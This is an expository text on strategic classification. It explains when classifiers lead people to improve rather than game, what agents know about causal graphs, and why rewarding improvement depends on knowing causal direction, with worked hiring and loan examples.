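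Achieving the most improvement can require a classifier that uses descendants of the outcome. Yan and colleagues consider the chain with Y := U_Y·X₁ and X₂ := Y, where X₁ is between 2 and 3, and U_Y is 1 with probability p > ½ and −1 otherwise. The best predictor from X₁ alone is (2p − 1)X₁, which leads everyone to raise X₁ by 1. With p = 0.75, this raises Y by 1 for three quarters of people and lowers it by 1 for the rest, an average improvement of 0.5. A classifier that rewards people for raising X₁ if X₂ is positive, and for lowering it if X₂ is negative, achieves an average improvement of 1, because the sign of X₂ shows which direction helps each person and the reward is too small to make changing that sign worthwhile.

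Yan and colleagues conclude that predicting from direct causes is not always best for improvement in general graphs. But the cause is the multiplicative noise, since the argument for improvement above works for any graph with additive noise if the company observes all the direct causes.

### Recommendation letters

Yan and colleagues illustrate these points with PhD admissions. Y is research ability, and recommendation letters and earlier papers are effects of it. In their graph, studying mathematics improves an applicant's research ability, her grasp of the literature and her score on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate school.

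An applicant usually can't write her own recommendation letters, so her most efficient way to get better ones may be to do better research. Letters can therefore be good to reward, although they have no effect on her ability. But she can practise for the GRE directly, which may improve only her score. Rewarding GRE scores might still get some applicants to study mathematics, which also raises the score, but only if test practice isn't an easier way to raise it.

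Letters are also useful for prediction because they have less noise than papers in the graph, which makes them better evidence of ability. This is separate from how hard they are to fake. The portfolio in the model with α = 0.1 has little noise but is easy to fake, and a feature can also be hard to fake but too noisy to tell applicants apart.

A good proxy can also reward several causes at once. Suppose four kinds of study each add 1 to ability per unit of effort, and a student's squared efforts can total at most 1. If the classifier rewards one kind of study, she puts all her effort into it and her ability rises by 1. If it rewards a proxy with α = 10, she spreads her effort across all four and her ability rises by almost the maximum of 2. Yan and colleagues suggest that proxies may be useful for this reason when a decision-maker wants a rule with few features.

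All of this depends on faking remaining difficult, and it can quickly become easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before large language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, and tailoring predicted whether workers would complete the job. Afterwards, employers placed much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion. In a simulation of the earlier market without informative proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

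*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports a similar result on the same platform. After the platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and employers turned to work histories instead.

Neither study shows that writing tailored proposals made anyone a better programmer, so they are evidence about prediction, not improvement. They do show how much an effect of ability can depend on the effort needed to produce it. In Galdin and Silbert's model, able workers write better proposals because writing them is easier for them. If writing becomes effortless for everyone, the arrow from ability to proposals disappears from the causal graph.

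### What a verdict needs besides the graph

A result by Efthymiou and colleagues makes the missing information explicit. Suppose an agent knows the classifier and a linear causal graph, and wants to raise her score by a fixed amount at the lowest cost. If costs are proportional to effort, she needs to change only one feature, the one with the highest ratio of contribution to cost. A feature's contribution includes its effects on the score along every path in the graph.

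In the chain, a unit of training adds α to the score and a unit of polishing adds 1. If every unit of either activity costs the same, applicants put all their effort into polishing when α = 0.9 and all of it into training when α = 1.1. With the earlier budget on squared efforts, the same two values of α give improvements of 0.67 and 0.74. Improvement therefore depends on the shape of the cost function as well as the cost of each activity. It also depends on foresight, because an applicant who did not realise that training would improve her portfolio would have no reason to train under either cost function.

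Prices also differ between people. Suppose α = 1 and each applicant can afford one unit of training. For half of them, polishing costs twice as much as training, and for the other half it costs half as much. The first half train and gain one unit of skill each, while the others polish and gain none, so I(f) = ½. A company would need to know each group's prices to predict this, and its records of applicants from before it published the classifier do not contain them.

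## What the agent is assumed to know about the graph

Whether a classifier produces improvement depends on applicants' costs and on what they know about the causal graph. Papers make very different assumptions about this knowledge, and in the running example, changing the assumption is enough to move I(f), the average change in skill, from 0 to 1.

### Three agents and one classifier

Suppose the equations are still X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := Y + U_Z, and the company scores applicants on the portfolio alone, f = z. Training by a_X and polishing by a_Z costs an applicant ½(a_X² + a_Z²). The calculation below, which is original to this reference, compares three applicants who differ only in what they know and how their changes work.

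The applicant in Miller and colleagues' model picks the action a that maximises f(x + a) minus its cost. She takes x + a to be her final features, so she expects an extra unit of training to change only her training. She sees no benefit in that, because the company ignores training. She therefore maximises a_Z − ½a_Z², which gives a_Z = 1, and her skill doesn't change.

An applicant who knows the graph and makes hard interventions sees that a unit of training will add a unit to her portfolio score, as long as she leaves the portfolio alone. Training by 1 gives her a payoff of 1 − ½ = ½, and so does polishing by 1. Doing both is worse than either, because setting the portfolio score directly removes the arrow from skill to portfolio, so the training takes effort but adds nothing to her score. She is indifferent between training and polishing, so I(f) is 1 if all such applicants train and 0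 if they all polish.

If her interventions are soft, the arrow stays in place and her score rises by a_X + a_Z. She maximises a_X + a_Z − ½(a_X² + a_Z²), so she sets a_X = a_Z = 1.

| Applicant | Training | Polishing | Rise in score | Net benefit | I(f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores knock-on effects | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Knows the graph, hard interventions | 1 (or 0) | 0 (or 1) | 1 | ½ | 1 (or 0) |
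| Knows the graph, soft interventions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A small change in how much skill adds to the portfolio score would break the tie in the middle row. If each unit of skill added 1.1, training would yield 0.605 and polishing 0.5, so the hard-intervention applicant would train by 1.1. If it added 0.9, she would only polish. The soft-intervention applicant would train by 1.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so her improvement changes gradually, while the hard-intervention applicant's drops to zero.

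The same assumptions also affect which classifier the company should choose. The next table gives I(f) for three classifiers at the same costs.

| Classifier | Ignores knock-on effects | Knows the graph, hard | Knows the graph, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X (training only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X + Z)/2 (best predictor) | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Z (portfolio only) | 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |

The best predictor has half the squared error of a classifier that uses training alone. The company can get that accuracy without losing any improvement if applicants know the graph, but it loses half the improvement if they don't. A company that is unsure what its applicants know can only be sure of the result in the first row of the table.

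### Knowledge hidden in the cost function

Miller and colleagues' cost function assigns a cost to moving from one list of features to another. That cost can already take the graph into account, so it doesn't follow that they assume agents are ignorant of it.

Suppose the soft-intervention applicant ends up with her training higher by d_X and her portfolio score higher by d_Z. She trained by d_X, and the training lifted her portfolio by the same amount, so she polished by only d_Z − d_X. In terms of final features, her cost is

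½(d_X² + (d_Z − d_X)²) = ½(2d_X² − 2d_X d_Z + d_Z²).

This is a cost function of the kind Miller and colleagues use, with C₁₁ = 2, C₁₂ = −1 and C₂₂ = 1. Its determinant is 1, so their formula I(f) = −C₁₂ applies and again gives 1. The equivalence holds for any classifier, because rewriting the cost did not involve f. An applicant who knows the cost of every combination of final features effectively knows how strongly training affects her portfolio.

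So the company can't tell from applicants' responses whether they foresee the effects of training or find training and polishing easier to do together. The difference matters when the company measures costs. If it asks applicants how many hours of work a unit of polishing takes, it learns the cost of effort, but it also needs the graph and the applicants' knowledge of it to predict their responses. The zero in the first table comes from applying a cost of separate efforts to final features, which counts a rise in the applicant's portfolio as costly even though it took her no work.

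### When changes are hard and when they are soft

The choice between hard and soft interventions matters only when an applicant also changes one of the feature's causes. Yan and colleagues choose soft interventions to preserve the effects of that change, but whether those effects persist depends on the action. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give examples of both kinds. Someone who borrows from family to raise a bank balance can keep saving part of each salary, so the intervention is soft. A farmer who moves a rice paddy to a higher altitude, where it is colder, can build a climate-controlled greenhouse. This intervention is hard because altitude no longer affects the temperature of the crop. Some actions can be only one kind. A dose of insulin is soft because it adds to what the body already regulates, while an amputation is hard. Karimi and colleagues conclude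 that the modeller has to choose the type of intervention for each variable, based on what the variable means, before computing any best response.

In the hiring example, tidying up old projects is plausibly a soft intervention, since a better engineer has better projects to tidy. Buying a finished portfolio is a hard intervention, because the portfolio's quality doesn't depend on the buyer's skill. If applicants can buy portfolios, a company should expect some to train and others to buy, but few to do both. It should expect most applicants to do some training and some tidying if tidying is the only other option. Yan and colleagues use soft interventions for every feature, which makes proxies look like better incentives than they are wherever people can replace the proxy outright.

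### Why agents might know more than the decision-maker

Yan and colleagues observe that most earlier work has agents optimise f(x + a), which implicitly assumes that no feature affects another. They find this unrealistic when a causal graph links the features, so they assume that agents know the graph and that the company initially does not. They defend this assumption by analogy with *principal-agent models* in economics, where an agent knows more than the principal who hires or rewards her. Agents in strategic classification already know their true features before they change anything, and Yan and colleagues extend this advantage to knowledge of the graph.

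The analogy is weaker than it looks. In the economic models, an agent's advantage usually concerns herself, such as how hard she worked. How strongly training affects skill is a general fact, and a company with thousands of records and the money for a trial is better placed to find it out than one applicant is. The agents also need more than the arrows. To compute her best response, an agent has to predict each feature from

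x′_j = g_j(x′_pa(j), u_j) + a_j,

where pa(j) stands for the direct causes of feature j, g_j for its equation and u_j for her own noise term. In a linear model the noise cancels out and she needs only the strengths of the arrows, but even those are a lot to know.

Still, the assumption is reasonable for effects that people have experienced themselves. Most PhD applicants, for instance, could work out that maths courses help with more than the GRE. The assumption is much less plausible for slow or invisible effects, such as that of diet on cholesterol, which the doctor almost certainly knows more about than the patient.

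An agent that ignores knock-on effects can make more effort than it needs to. Karimi and colleagues describe a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. If she ignores the link between salary and savings, she will think she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if she saves 30 per cent of any rise, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to her savings, worth $15,000 in the score. Karimi and colleagues also fitted a small causal model to German credit data and computed advice for 50 rejected people. Advice that ignored the links required on average 39 per cent more effort than advice that used them when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These figures assume that the fitted links are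 right.

There is evidence that people often respond poorly even when there is no graph to know. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people to advise a relative on a college application. Each person saw an accurate chart of how much an AI system weighted either two or four features, such as the resume and the interview, and had ten hours to divide among them. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points to it, and later hours added less. Of the 52 people shown similar weights, 35 found the best division, but only 6 of the 48 shown unequal weights did. Most put too few hours into the most important feature, and in the version with four unequally weighted features, 18 of 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile that the best division left out.

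Real applicants might do better than the participants, who had little at stake in a survey that took about five and a half minutes and paid by the hour. But the task was easier than the one Yan and colleagues' agents solve, because the features did not affect one another and the participants could see the costs on the page.

People can also get advice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 agents in each of five settings, including hiring and loans. The agents did not know the decision rule and followed a language model's advice (from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5) on how to divide their effort. In most settings, their average scores and qualifications rose about as much as those of agents who computed a best response, and sometimes more. This suggests that an agent may not need to know the classifier herself. The simulations are weaker evidence about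 whether she needs causal knowledge, because changing one feature never changed another and qualification was measured by a function fitted to past data.

### Sure of the arrows, unsure of their strengths

An agent may know which arrows exist but not how strong they are, which puts her between an agent who ignores the graph and one who knows all of it. Efthymiou and colleagues model her with a *contribution matrix*. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which a unit of effort on feature i changes feature j, summed over all paths. The diagonal entries are 1, since effort on a feature changes that feature one for one. Multiplying the matrix by the classifier's weights gives the change in score from a unit of effort on each feature.

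For training and portfolio in the running example, the matrix is

| Effort on | Effect on training | Effect on portfolio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 1 | 1 |
| Portfolio | 0 | 1 |

Skill has no row because it is not a feature, and the path through it appears as a single arrow of weight 1. If f = z, both kinds of effort contribute 1. If the company added up certificates and portfolio scores, training would contribute 2 because it raises both. Collecting certificates and polishing would contribute 1 each. An applicant with full information would then put effort only into training if prices were equal and costs were proportional to effort, even though the company does not look at training.

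Efthymiou and colleagues model uncertainty by giving the agent normally distributed beliefs about the strengths of the arrows, the classifier's weights, or both. An agent who falls short of the pass mark looks for the least effort that will close the gap with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is a standard convex optimisation problem if she is unsure about only one of the two and δ is at most ½. If she is unsure about both, the problem is not convex and may be very hard to solve.

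Suppose an applicant needs one more point on f = z and wants to be 90 per cent sure of getting it. She knows that a unit of polishing adds exactly 1. She believes that a unit of training adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of ½. To be 90 per cent sure, she has to discount each unit of training by 1.28 standard deviations, so it counts for only 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If her cost is √(a_X² + a_Z²), she does 0.32 units of training and 0.89 of polishing. Without the uncertainty, she would do half a unit of each. If the standard deviation were above 0.78, she would not train at all.

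The uncertainty discourages training here because training affects the score only through arrows. Polishing does not rely on any arrows, so doubts about the graph do not discourage it. An agent who knows the classifier but is unsure how strong the arrows are will therefore tend to move her effort downstream, towards the features that are easiest to game. Efthymiou and colleagues show that, in general, effort goes to features with a high expected contribution and a low variance, and that this can conflict with what the decision-maker wants.

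Under uncertainty, an agent with proportional costs may also change more than one feature. Suppose two courses each add 1 per unit on average, with independent standard deviations of ½ and equal prices. To gain one point with 90 per cent probability, she would need 2.78 units of a single course, but only 1.83 units in total if she split them equally, because a good result in one course can offset a poor result in the other. Some targets are unattainable. If a course adds 1 per unit on average with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 16 per cent chance that it adds nothing or does harm, so no amount of it can make her more than 84 per cent sure of passing.

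Agents may also have to work out the classifier from the people around them. In a follow-up, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, keep the contribution matrix but have each agent fit a linear rule to the features and scores of members of her own group. If several rules fit equally well, she picks the one with the smallest weights. (Their definition adds the weights along a path instead of multiplying them. This seems to be a slip, since two arrows of strength ½ in a row pass on a quarter of a change, not all of it.)

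This kind of ignorance can produce improvement by accident. Suppose the company uses f = z, and everyone in one group has a portfolio score equal to their training. Nobody in the group can tell which of the two the company rewards, and the smallest weights that fit are ½ on each. Under the cost ½(a_X² + a_Z²), a member who ignores knock-on effects then trains by ½, but she would not have trained if she had known the classifier.

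### A case study of heart disease

Efthymiou and colleagues apply their model to the earlier example of a doctor who prefers lifestyle changes to medical treatment for lowering patients' risk of cardiovascular disease. They take eight features from a 2024 medical study by Hasani and colleagues. Four describe lifestyle (alcohol, diet, physical activity and smoking), and four are conditions (diabetes, high blood fats, hypertension and obesity). Lifestyle is hard to observe, and patients misreport it, so the doctor's classifier uses only the conditions. The case study considers four classifiers, each based on one condition.

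All the arrows run from lifestyle to conditions. The medical study asked experts how strongly they agreed that each link was causal, and Efthymiou and colleagues turned the answers into weights between 0 and 1. The table shows how much a unit of effort on each lifestyle feature contributes to each classifier, where treating the condition directly always contributes 1. The last column is the size of a patient's lifestyle effort divided by the size of her total effort. Both sizes are square roots of sums of squares, so equal amounts of lifestyle change and treatment would give 0.71. The figures in that column come from Efthymiou and colleagues' formula for a patient who knows the classifier and whose cost is the size of her total effort.

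| Condition scored | Alcohol | Diet | Activity | Smoking | Lifestyle ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypertension | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Obesity | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Diabetes | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| High blood fats | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Patients who know the graph put most of their effort into features that the doctor never sees. Each lifestyle feature contributes less than direct treatment, but there are several, and spreading effort across them is easier than concentrating it. A patient who ignored knock-on effects would score 0 in every row, because she would change only the condition that the doctor measures. Whether these classifiers succeed therefore depends entirely on patients knowing the arrows in the graph.

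The experiments then make patients unsure how much weight the doctor gives each of the four conditions, with the same standard deviation σ for each weight. As σ grows, the ratio falls under every classifier. With the hypertension classifier, for example, treating hypertension contributes 1 with a standard deviation of σ. A better diet contributes 0.84 with a larger standard deviation, 1.69σ, because diet affects all four conditions and its contribution therefore depends on all four uncertain weights.

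Part of this effect comes from an odd feature of the assumed beliefs. When the model for the hypertension classifier is solved with the published weights, at the greatest uncertainty at which the patient can still reach her target, the ratio falls from 0.85 to about 0.50. Effort on diet and exercise nearly vanishes. She also puts effort into worsening her diabetes, blood fats and weight, to cancel the improvements that come from smoking and drinking less. Under normally distributed beliefs centred on zero, the doctor is as likely to reward diabetes as to penalise it, so any change in diabetes adds risk with no expected benefit. No real patient believes this, and if the beliefs ruled out a reward for diabetes, lifestyle changes would look safer and the ratio would probably fall less.

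The study's weights measure how far experts agree that a link exists, not how large the effect is, and experts could be certain of a very small effect. No patients took part in the study. The case study illustrates how the model works, but the ratios don't estimate what patients would do.

### When agents are wrong about the arrows

The agents in this model always know which arrows exist, even when they are unsure how strong those arrows are. Efthymiou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unreasonable when there are many features. It rules out the common mistake of working hard on a feature that one wrongly believes to be a cause.

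Suppose an applicant believes the usual model, but the true model is the reversed one that fits the same records, in which training has no effect on skill. If the company uses f = z and her interventions are soft, she increases her training by 1 and her polishing by 1, expecting her score to rise by 2. It rises by only 1, from the polishing, and her skill does not change. She has done the same things for the same reasons as the third applicant in the first table, but now I(f) = 0, so the classifier counts as incentivising gaming.

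Her mistake also doesn't count as an approximate best response under Miller and colleagues' definition, which requires a response to earn some positive fraction of the highest possible net benefit. The applicant who ignores knock-on effects qualifies even when interventions are soft, since she earns ½ out of a possible 1. The mistaken applicant gains 1 at a cost of 1, so her net benefit is zero, when she could have had ½ by polishing alone.

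Calling her training "gaming" seems wrong, because it did not raise her score and so fooled nobody. It counts as gaming only under the rule that every failure to improve is gaming. It is not gaming under the informal definition, which requires the prediction to change.

The harder case is a mistake that the classifier rewards. Suppose the company scores applicants on certificates, and an applicant wrongly believes that certificates cause skill. In the models above, this belief could not make her collect more of them, because agents improve only as a means to a better score. To represent someone who intends to improve, we have to let her value skill for its own sake. If she values a unit of skill at ½, believes that each certificate adds one unit, and collecting a certificates reduces her payoff by ½a², she collects 1.5 certificates instead of the 1 she would collect if she knew the truth.

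Under the positional definition, all 1.5 is gaming, which is right for the company's immediate purposes because the whole amount raises her score and none of it raises her skill. Under a definition based on intent, the extra half would not be gaming, but someone who took a useful course only to impress the company and accidentally became a better engineer would be gaming. The company cannot see what either applicant intended, and it cares about their skill, so it seems better to let "gaming" describe the effect of an action and to treat the mistaken belief that certificates build skill as a separate fact about the applicant. That mistake still matters for what the company should do, because telling her that certificates don't build skill would remove the extra half and let her put that effort into training. The remaining certificate will disappear only if the company stops rewarding it.

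## Why rewarding improvement takes knowledge of causal direction

Applicants can be wrong about which activities build skill, and so can the company. Its records may not correct the mistake. Let X be an applicant's open-source contributions and Y her engineering skill, and suppose both are standard normal with a correlation of ½. Two models produce exactly these records:

- Contributions build skill: X := U_X and Y := ½X + √¾ · U_Y
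- Skill leads to contributions: Y := V_Y and X := ½Y + √¾ · V_X

The noise terms are independent standard normals. The company scores applicants with f = x, and raising X by a costs ½a², so every applicant raises X by 1 under either model. Average skill rises by ½ if contributions build skill, but doesn't change if skill leads to contributions. The records, costs and responses are the same in both cases, so the company can't use them to predict which result it will get.

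Miller and colleagues raise this question about their own hiring example. They then ask whether some method of choosing classifiers could find rules that raise skill without working out what causes what. They prove that anyone with a method that always worked could use it to find the direction of the arrows in the causal graph.

### The Good Incentives Problem

Their formal version is the *Good Incentives Problem*. A solver receives the agents' cost function and the joint distribution of the features and the outcome. Agents make ε-best responses. The solver must return a classifier with I(f) > 0, or report failure if none exists. Haghtalab and colleagues study the harder problem of finding the classifier that raises the outcome most.

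In the opening example, the solver's inputs are the same under both models, but the correct answers differ. If contributions build skill, f = x is a correct answer. If skill leads to contributions, nothing an applicant does to X affects Y, so the solver should report failure. A procedure that used only these inputs would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. To always be right, a solver therefore needs other information, such as an experiment or an assumption about the equations.

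Miller and colleagues treat the solver as an *oracle*, a device that always answers correctly by unknown means, and ask what else its user could learn.

### Orienting one edge at a time

Their main theorem concerns a causal graph in which all variables are bounded and every cause can be changed to raise its effect on average. Someone who knows the skeleton of this graph (the graph without its arrowheads) can find the direction of every edge by calling the solver once per edge.

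The running example shows how. Its skeleton is X — Y — Z, for training, skill and portfolio score. To make the variables bounded, we cut off each noise term at −3 and 3, so that X lies within 3 of zero, Y within 6 and Z within 9. The procedure for the edge X — Y is:

1. Take Y as the outcome, and X and Z as features.
2. Add a copy of X as an extra feature, so that the classifier has a record of each applicant's original training.
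3. Make changes to X free, and charge 2B for any action that changes another feature, where B is the largest absolute value that any variable can take. Here B is 9, so the charge is 18.
4. Call the solver. If it returns a classifier, draw X → Y. If it reports failure, draw Y → X.

The charge works because a classifier's scores lie between −B and B, so a better score can gain an applicant at most 2B. A change that incurs the 2B charge therefore never leaves her better off than doing nothing, and she changes only X.

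If the true causal arrow is Y → X, then X isn't an ancestor of Y. No classifier can then raise skill by getting applicants to change X, so the solver must report failure.

If the true arrow is X → Y, a classifier that assigns 1 to applicants whose training equals 3 and 0 to everyone else raises average skill from 0 to 3. Moving to 3 is free and every other action has a payoff of zero or less, so even applicants who maximize their payoff only very roughly will move there. The solver therefore can't report failure, although it may return a different classifier.

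For the edge Y — Z, the user can take the portfolio score as the outcome and set applicants' cost of changing their skill to zero. The solver returns a classifier, so the arrow is Y → Z. She has now oriented both edges with two calls to the solver.

The copy of X made no difference here because the target was 3 for everyone. It matters when the target depends on where an applicant started. In the opening example X is unbounded, so if contributions build skill, more is always better and there is no best value to aim for. A classifier can instead pay 1 to each applicant whose contributions exceed her original number by exactly 1, but only if it has that number. (The variables needn't be bounded if classifiers can only give scores between 0 and 1, since a charge of 2 is then enough.)

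The copy is also the step that describes real applicants least well. Its equation sets it equal to X, so when an applicant changes X, the copy should change too, erasing the record of her starting value. The proof works because Miller and colleagues' agents ignore knock-on effects and expect the copy to keep its old value. If applicants foresaw these effects, the classifier would have to use records the company made before publishing it.

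### Why every cause must be able to raise its effect

The procedure treats the solver's failure as evidence for the reverse arrow. This is valid only if every true cause can be used to raise its effect. Miller and colleagues therefore assume that for every arrow V → W, some rule raises the average of W by giving each agent a new value of V based on her variables other than W. The assumption fails for Y = εX, the earlier equation in which changing X changes everyone's outcome but not the average. The solver would fail, and its user would wrongly draw Y → X.

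She could catch this error by calling the solver again with X and Y swapped. If Y caused X in a way that satisfied the assumption, the solver would return a classifier that raised X. Under Y = εX, it would report failure again, and she would know to leave the edge undirected.

Miller and colleagues prove that the assumption holds if the graph has additive noise and the distribution is *faithful* to it. With additive noise, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus its own noise term. The noise shifts an agent's outcome by the same amount whatever its causes' values, so it doesn't affect which value of a cause is best for her. Under the earlier equation Y := X − ¼X² + U_Y, for example, the best amount of training is 2 for every applicant, whatever her aptitude. Moving everyone to 2 raises average skill from −¼ to 1, even though some applicants then train less.

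Faithfulness means that two variables are independent in the data only when the graph implies it. This excludes effects that cancel exactly, as in the earlier example of training and lost sleep, where skill is independent of training even though an arrow leads from training to skill. If effects don't cancel, some values of the cause are better than others, and a classifier can reward the better ones.

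### Costs that rise only with real improvement

Several papers on strategic classification assume that only actions that raise an agent's true quality have a cost. Miller and colleagues find versions of this assumption in work by Milli and colleagues, by Khajehnejad and colleagues, and by Braverman and Garg, and call such cost functions *outcome-monotonic*. With such a function, an action has zero cost exactly when it doesn't raise the agent's expected outcome, and an action that raises it more than another has a higher cost.

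(The paper applies the second condition to all actions, which contradicts the first. An action that lowers the outcome and one that leaves it unchanged would both have to be free, yet have different costs. The definition is consistent if the second condition covers only actions that raise the outcome.)

To write down such a function, the company has to know the direction of the arrows. If contributions build skill, adding to them must be costly. If skill leads to contributions, every change to them must be free. If the company instead estimated quality from its records, as the average skill at each level of contributions, it would get ½x under both models. Adding contributions would then be costly in both cases, which is right only if they build skill.

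The proof for cost functions follows the same plan as the one for classifiers. For each edge, the user picks one end as the outcome, allows agents to change only the other end, and uses a solver to find an outcome-monotonic cost function. If the function is zero for every agent and every action, the edge points away from the outcome. Otherwise, it points toward the outcome.

In some graphs, a single cost function is enough to identify all the causes of the outcome. Miller and colleagues give an example with n features that affect Y linearly and m features that don't affect it. Someone who evaluates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature by 1, for an agent whose features are all zero, can tell which features are causes and whether each one raises or lowers Y. This takes 2(n + m) evaluations. Suppose skill is twice training minus overtime, plus noise, and portfolios reflect skill.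 Six evaluations give these results:

| Feature | Cost of adding 1 | Cost of subtracting 1 | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Positive | 0 | Raises skill |
| Overtime | 0 | Positive | Lowers skill |
| Portfolio | 0 | 0 | Doesn't affect skill |

Adding a unit of training must also cost more than cutting a unit of overtime, because it raises skill by 2, while cutting overtime raises it by 1.

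This does not apply to the prices applicants actually face, which can be far from outcome-monotonic. A finished portfolio, for example, costs money but adds nothing to the buyer's skill. A company that surveyed applicants about their costs would learn how they were likely to respond to a classifier, but it couldn't infer the causes of skill from their answers.

### One success is not a causal graph

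The theorem requires a solver that works for any outcome and any cost function. In the running example, one call to the solver sets the cost of changing skill to zero and treats the portfolio as the goal, which no company would want to do. A real company has one outcome and one set of costs, and a classifier that works for them may reveal little about causal direction. For example, if the company uses the best predictor (X + Z)/2 and applicants ignore knock-on effects, average skill rises by ½. The company can conclude that at least one of the features its applicants changed causes skill, but not which one.

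Raising skill requires knowing which features are ancestors of skill, but not the direction of every arrow in the graph. For example, the direction of an arrow between two effects of skill doesn't matter.

Later papers often overstate the result. Podimata writes that designing rules that reward improvement is equivalent to identifying the causal model. The proof shows only that a solver for the design problem can be used to find the directions of the arrows, and it assumes the skeleton is already known. Efthymiou and colleagues say the task is as hard as learning the causal graph, much as Miller and colleagues do in their introduction, but learning the graph normally includes finding the skeleton. Góis and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that incentivising improvement requires learning causal features. But a classifier that uses only portfolios can raise skill under the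 right costs, and a company can choose one without learning anything about causes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld conclude more carefully that anyone who deals with causal effects in this setting must assume something about the causal structure.

A similar theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), also depends on success across many tasks. It concerns a system that must keep making good decisions after interventions on the variables in its environment. For almost all environments, someone who knew the system's best decision after every intervention of a certain kind could reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities. They would do this by mixing interventions in varying proportions and finding the proportions at which the best decision changes. As with Y = εX, there are exceptions in which a cause changes the spread of a result but not its average.

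Richens and Everitt go further than Miller and colleagues. They prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions. They also show that when a system's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong and some weak arrows may be missing. Miller and colleagues don't cover imperfect solvers, but their proof handles each arrow separately, so a single wrong answer would reverse only one arrow.

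### When records do show direction

Miller and colleagues write that their results "are not hardness results per se". Their theorem links designing incentives to finding the direction of causal edges, so it establishes that incentive design is difficult only for cases where finding those directions is difficult. They see no barrier beyond the known limits on what observational data can identify, and these limits are narrower than the opening example suggests.

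Suppose skill depends on training and on a measured aptitude that has nothing to do with training. The skeleton, which is the graph without arrow directions, links skill to training and to aptitude. If either arrow led out of skill, training and aptitude would be correlated, because one would affect the other through skill or skill would affect both. If they are uncorrelated in the records, both arrows must lead to skill. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, state the general rule, due to Verma and Pearl, that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same cases of two variables with no arrow between them both causing a third.

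The shape of the noise can also reveal the causal direction. Suppose X and U_Y are independent, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y := X + U_Y. For any value of X, Y is spread over a range of width 2. But the range of X depends on Y. If Y is 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1, and if Y is 1.8, X must be between 0.8 and 1. No linear equation for X in terms of Y with independent additive noise fits these records, so if the true equation has that form, the arrow must be X → Y.

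Peters and colleagues report that a linear relationship between two variables can be reversed in this way only if the cause and the noise are both normal, as they are in the opening example. If they are normal but the relationship is curved, the causal direction can still be identified. Peters and colleagues conclude that ambiguous cases are rare among models with additive noise. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) extends the result for whole graphs to noise with a bounded range, if the range has no gaps.

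Miller and colleagues' theorem requires bounded variables, which excludes normal noise, and they prove its main assumption for graphs with additive noise. In such graphs, someone with enough records could usually work out the direction of the edges without a solver, which weakens the theorem in the setting where it is easiest to apply.

A company that assumed additive noise to decide which way an arrow points would still be combining its data with causal knowledge, because additive noise is a claim about how skill is produced. Without that assumption, some model with the arrow X → Y and some model with Y → X can always produce the same records for two variables.

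### Can incentives work without causal reasoning?

Miller and colleagues also claim, going beyond their theorem, that anyone who tries to reward improvement "without some sort of causal reasoning" will probably fail. They cite incentive schemes that failed, such as employers' rewards for punctuality, which don't seem to make workers more productive. But a list of failures doesn't show how often schemes succeed. The punctuality study, by Gubler and colleagues, also concerns awards that crowd out other motivation, so knowing which activities make workers productive might not have been enough to prevent the problem.

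A company can raise skill without knowing the direction of any causal arrow. Suppose it records open-source contributions O and coding-test scores T. Both have a correlation of ½ with skill Y and of ¼ with each other, and all three are standard normal. Three graphs fit these correlations: O → Y → T, T → Y → O, and O ← Y → T. The graph in which both features cause skill does not fit, because it would make O and T uncorrelated. If raising either feature by a costs ½a², and applicants ignore knock-on effects, average skill rises by the following amounts.

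| True graph | f = o | f = t | f = o + t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O → Y → T | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| T → Y → O | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| O ← Y → T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company rewards both features, skill rises whenever effort on either feature can raise it. But because the company doesn't know which features cause skill, each applicant spends 1 on effort instead of the ½ she would spend if it rewarded only one. Half of that effort is wasted, or all of it if skill causes both features.

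The company also can't tell in advance whether skill will rise. The theorem's proof uses a solver to get this information, so the solver must report failure when improvement is impossible. If it could recommend a harmless but useless classifier instead, its output wouldn't show which way the causal arrows point.

Rewarding both features still requires the causal assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two of the three. Suppose unrecorded family money L raises both contributions and skill, with X := L + U_X and Y := 2L − ½X + U_Y. Contributions and skill are then positively correlated, although each extra contribution lowers skill by ½, perhaps by taking time away from study. If the company rewarded contributions, it would therefore lower its applicants' skill.

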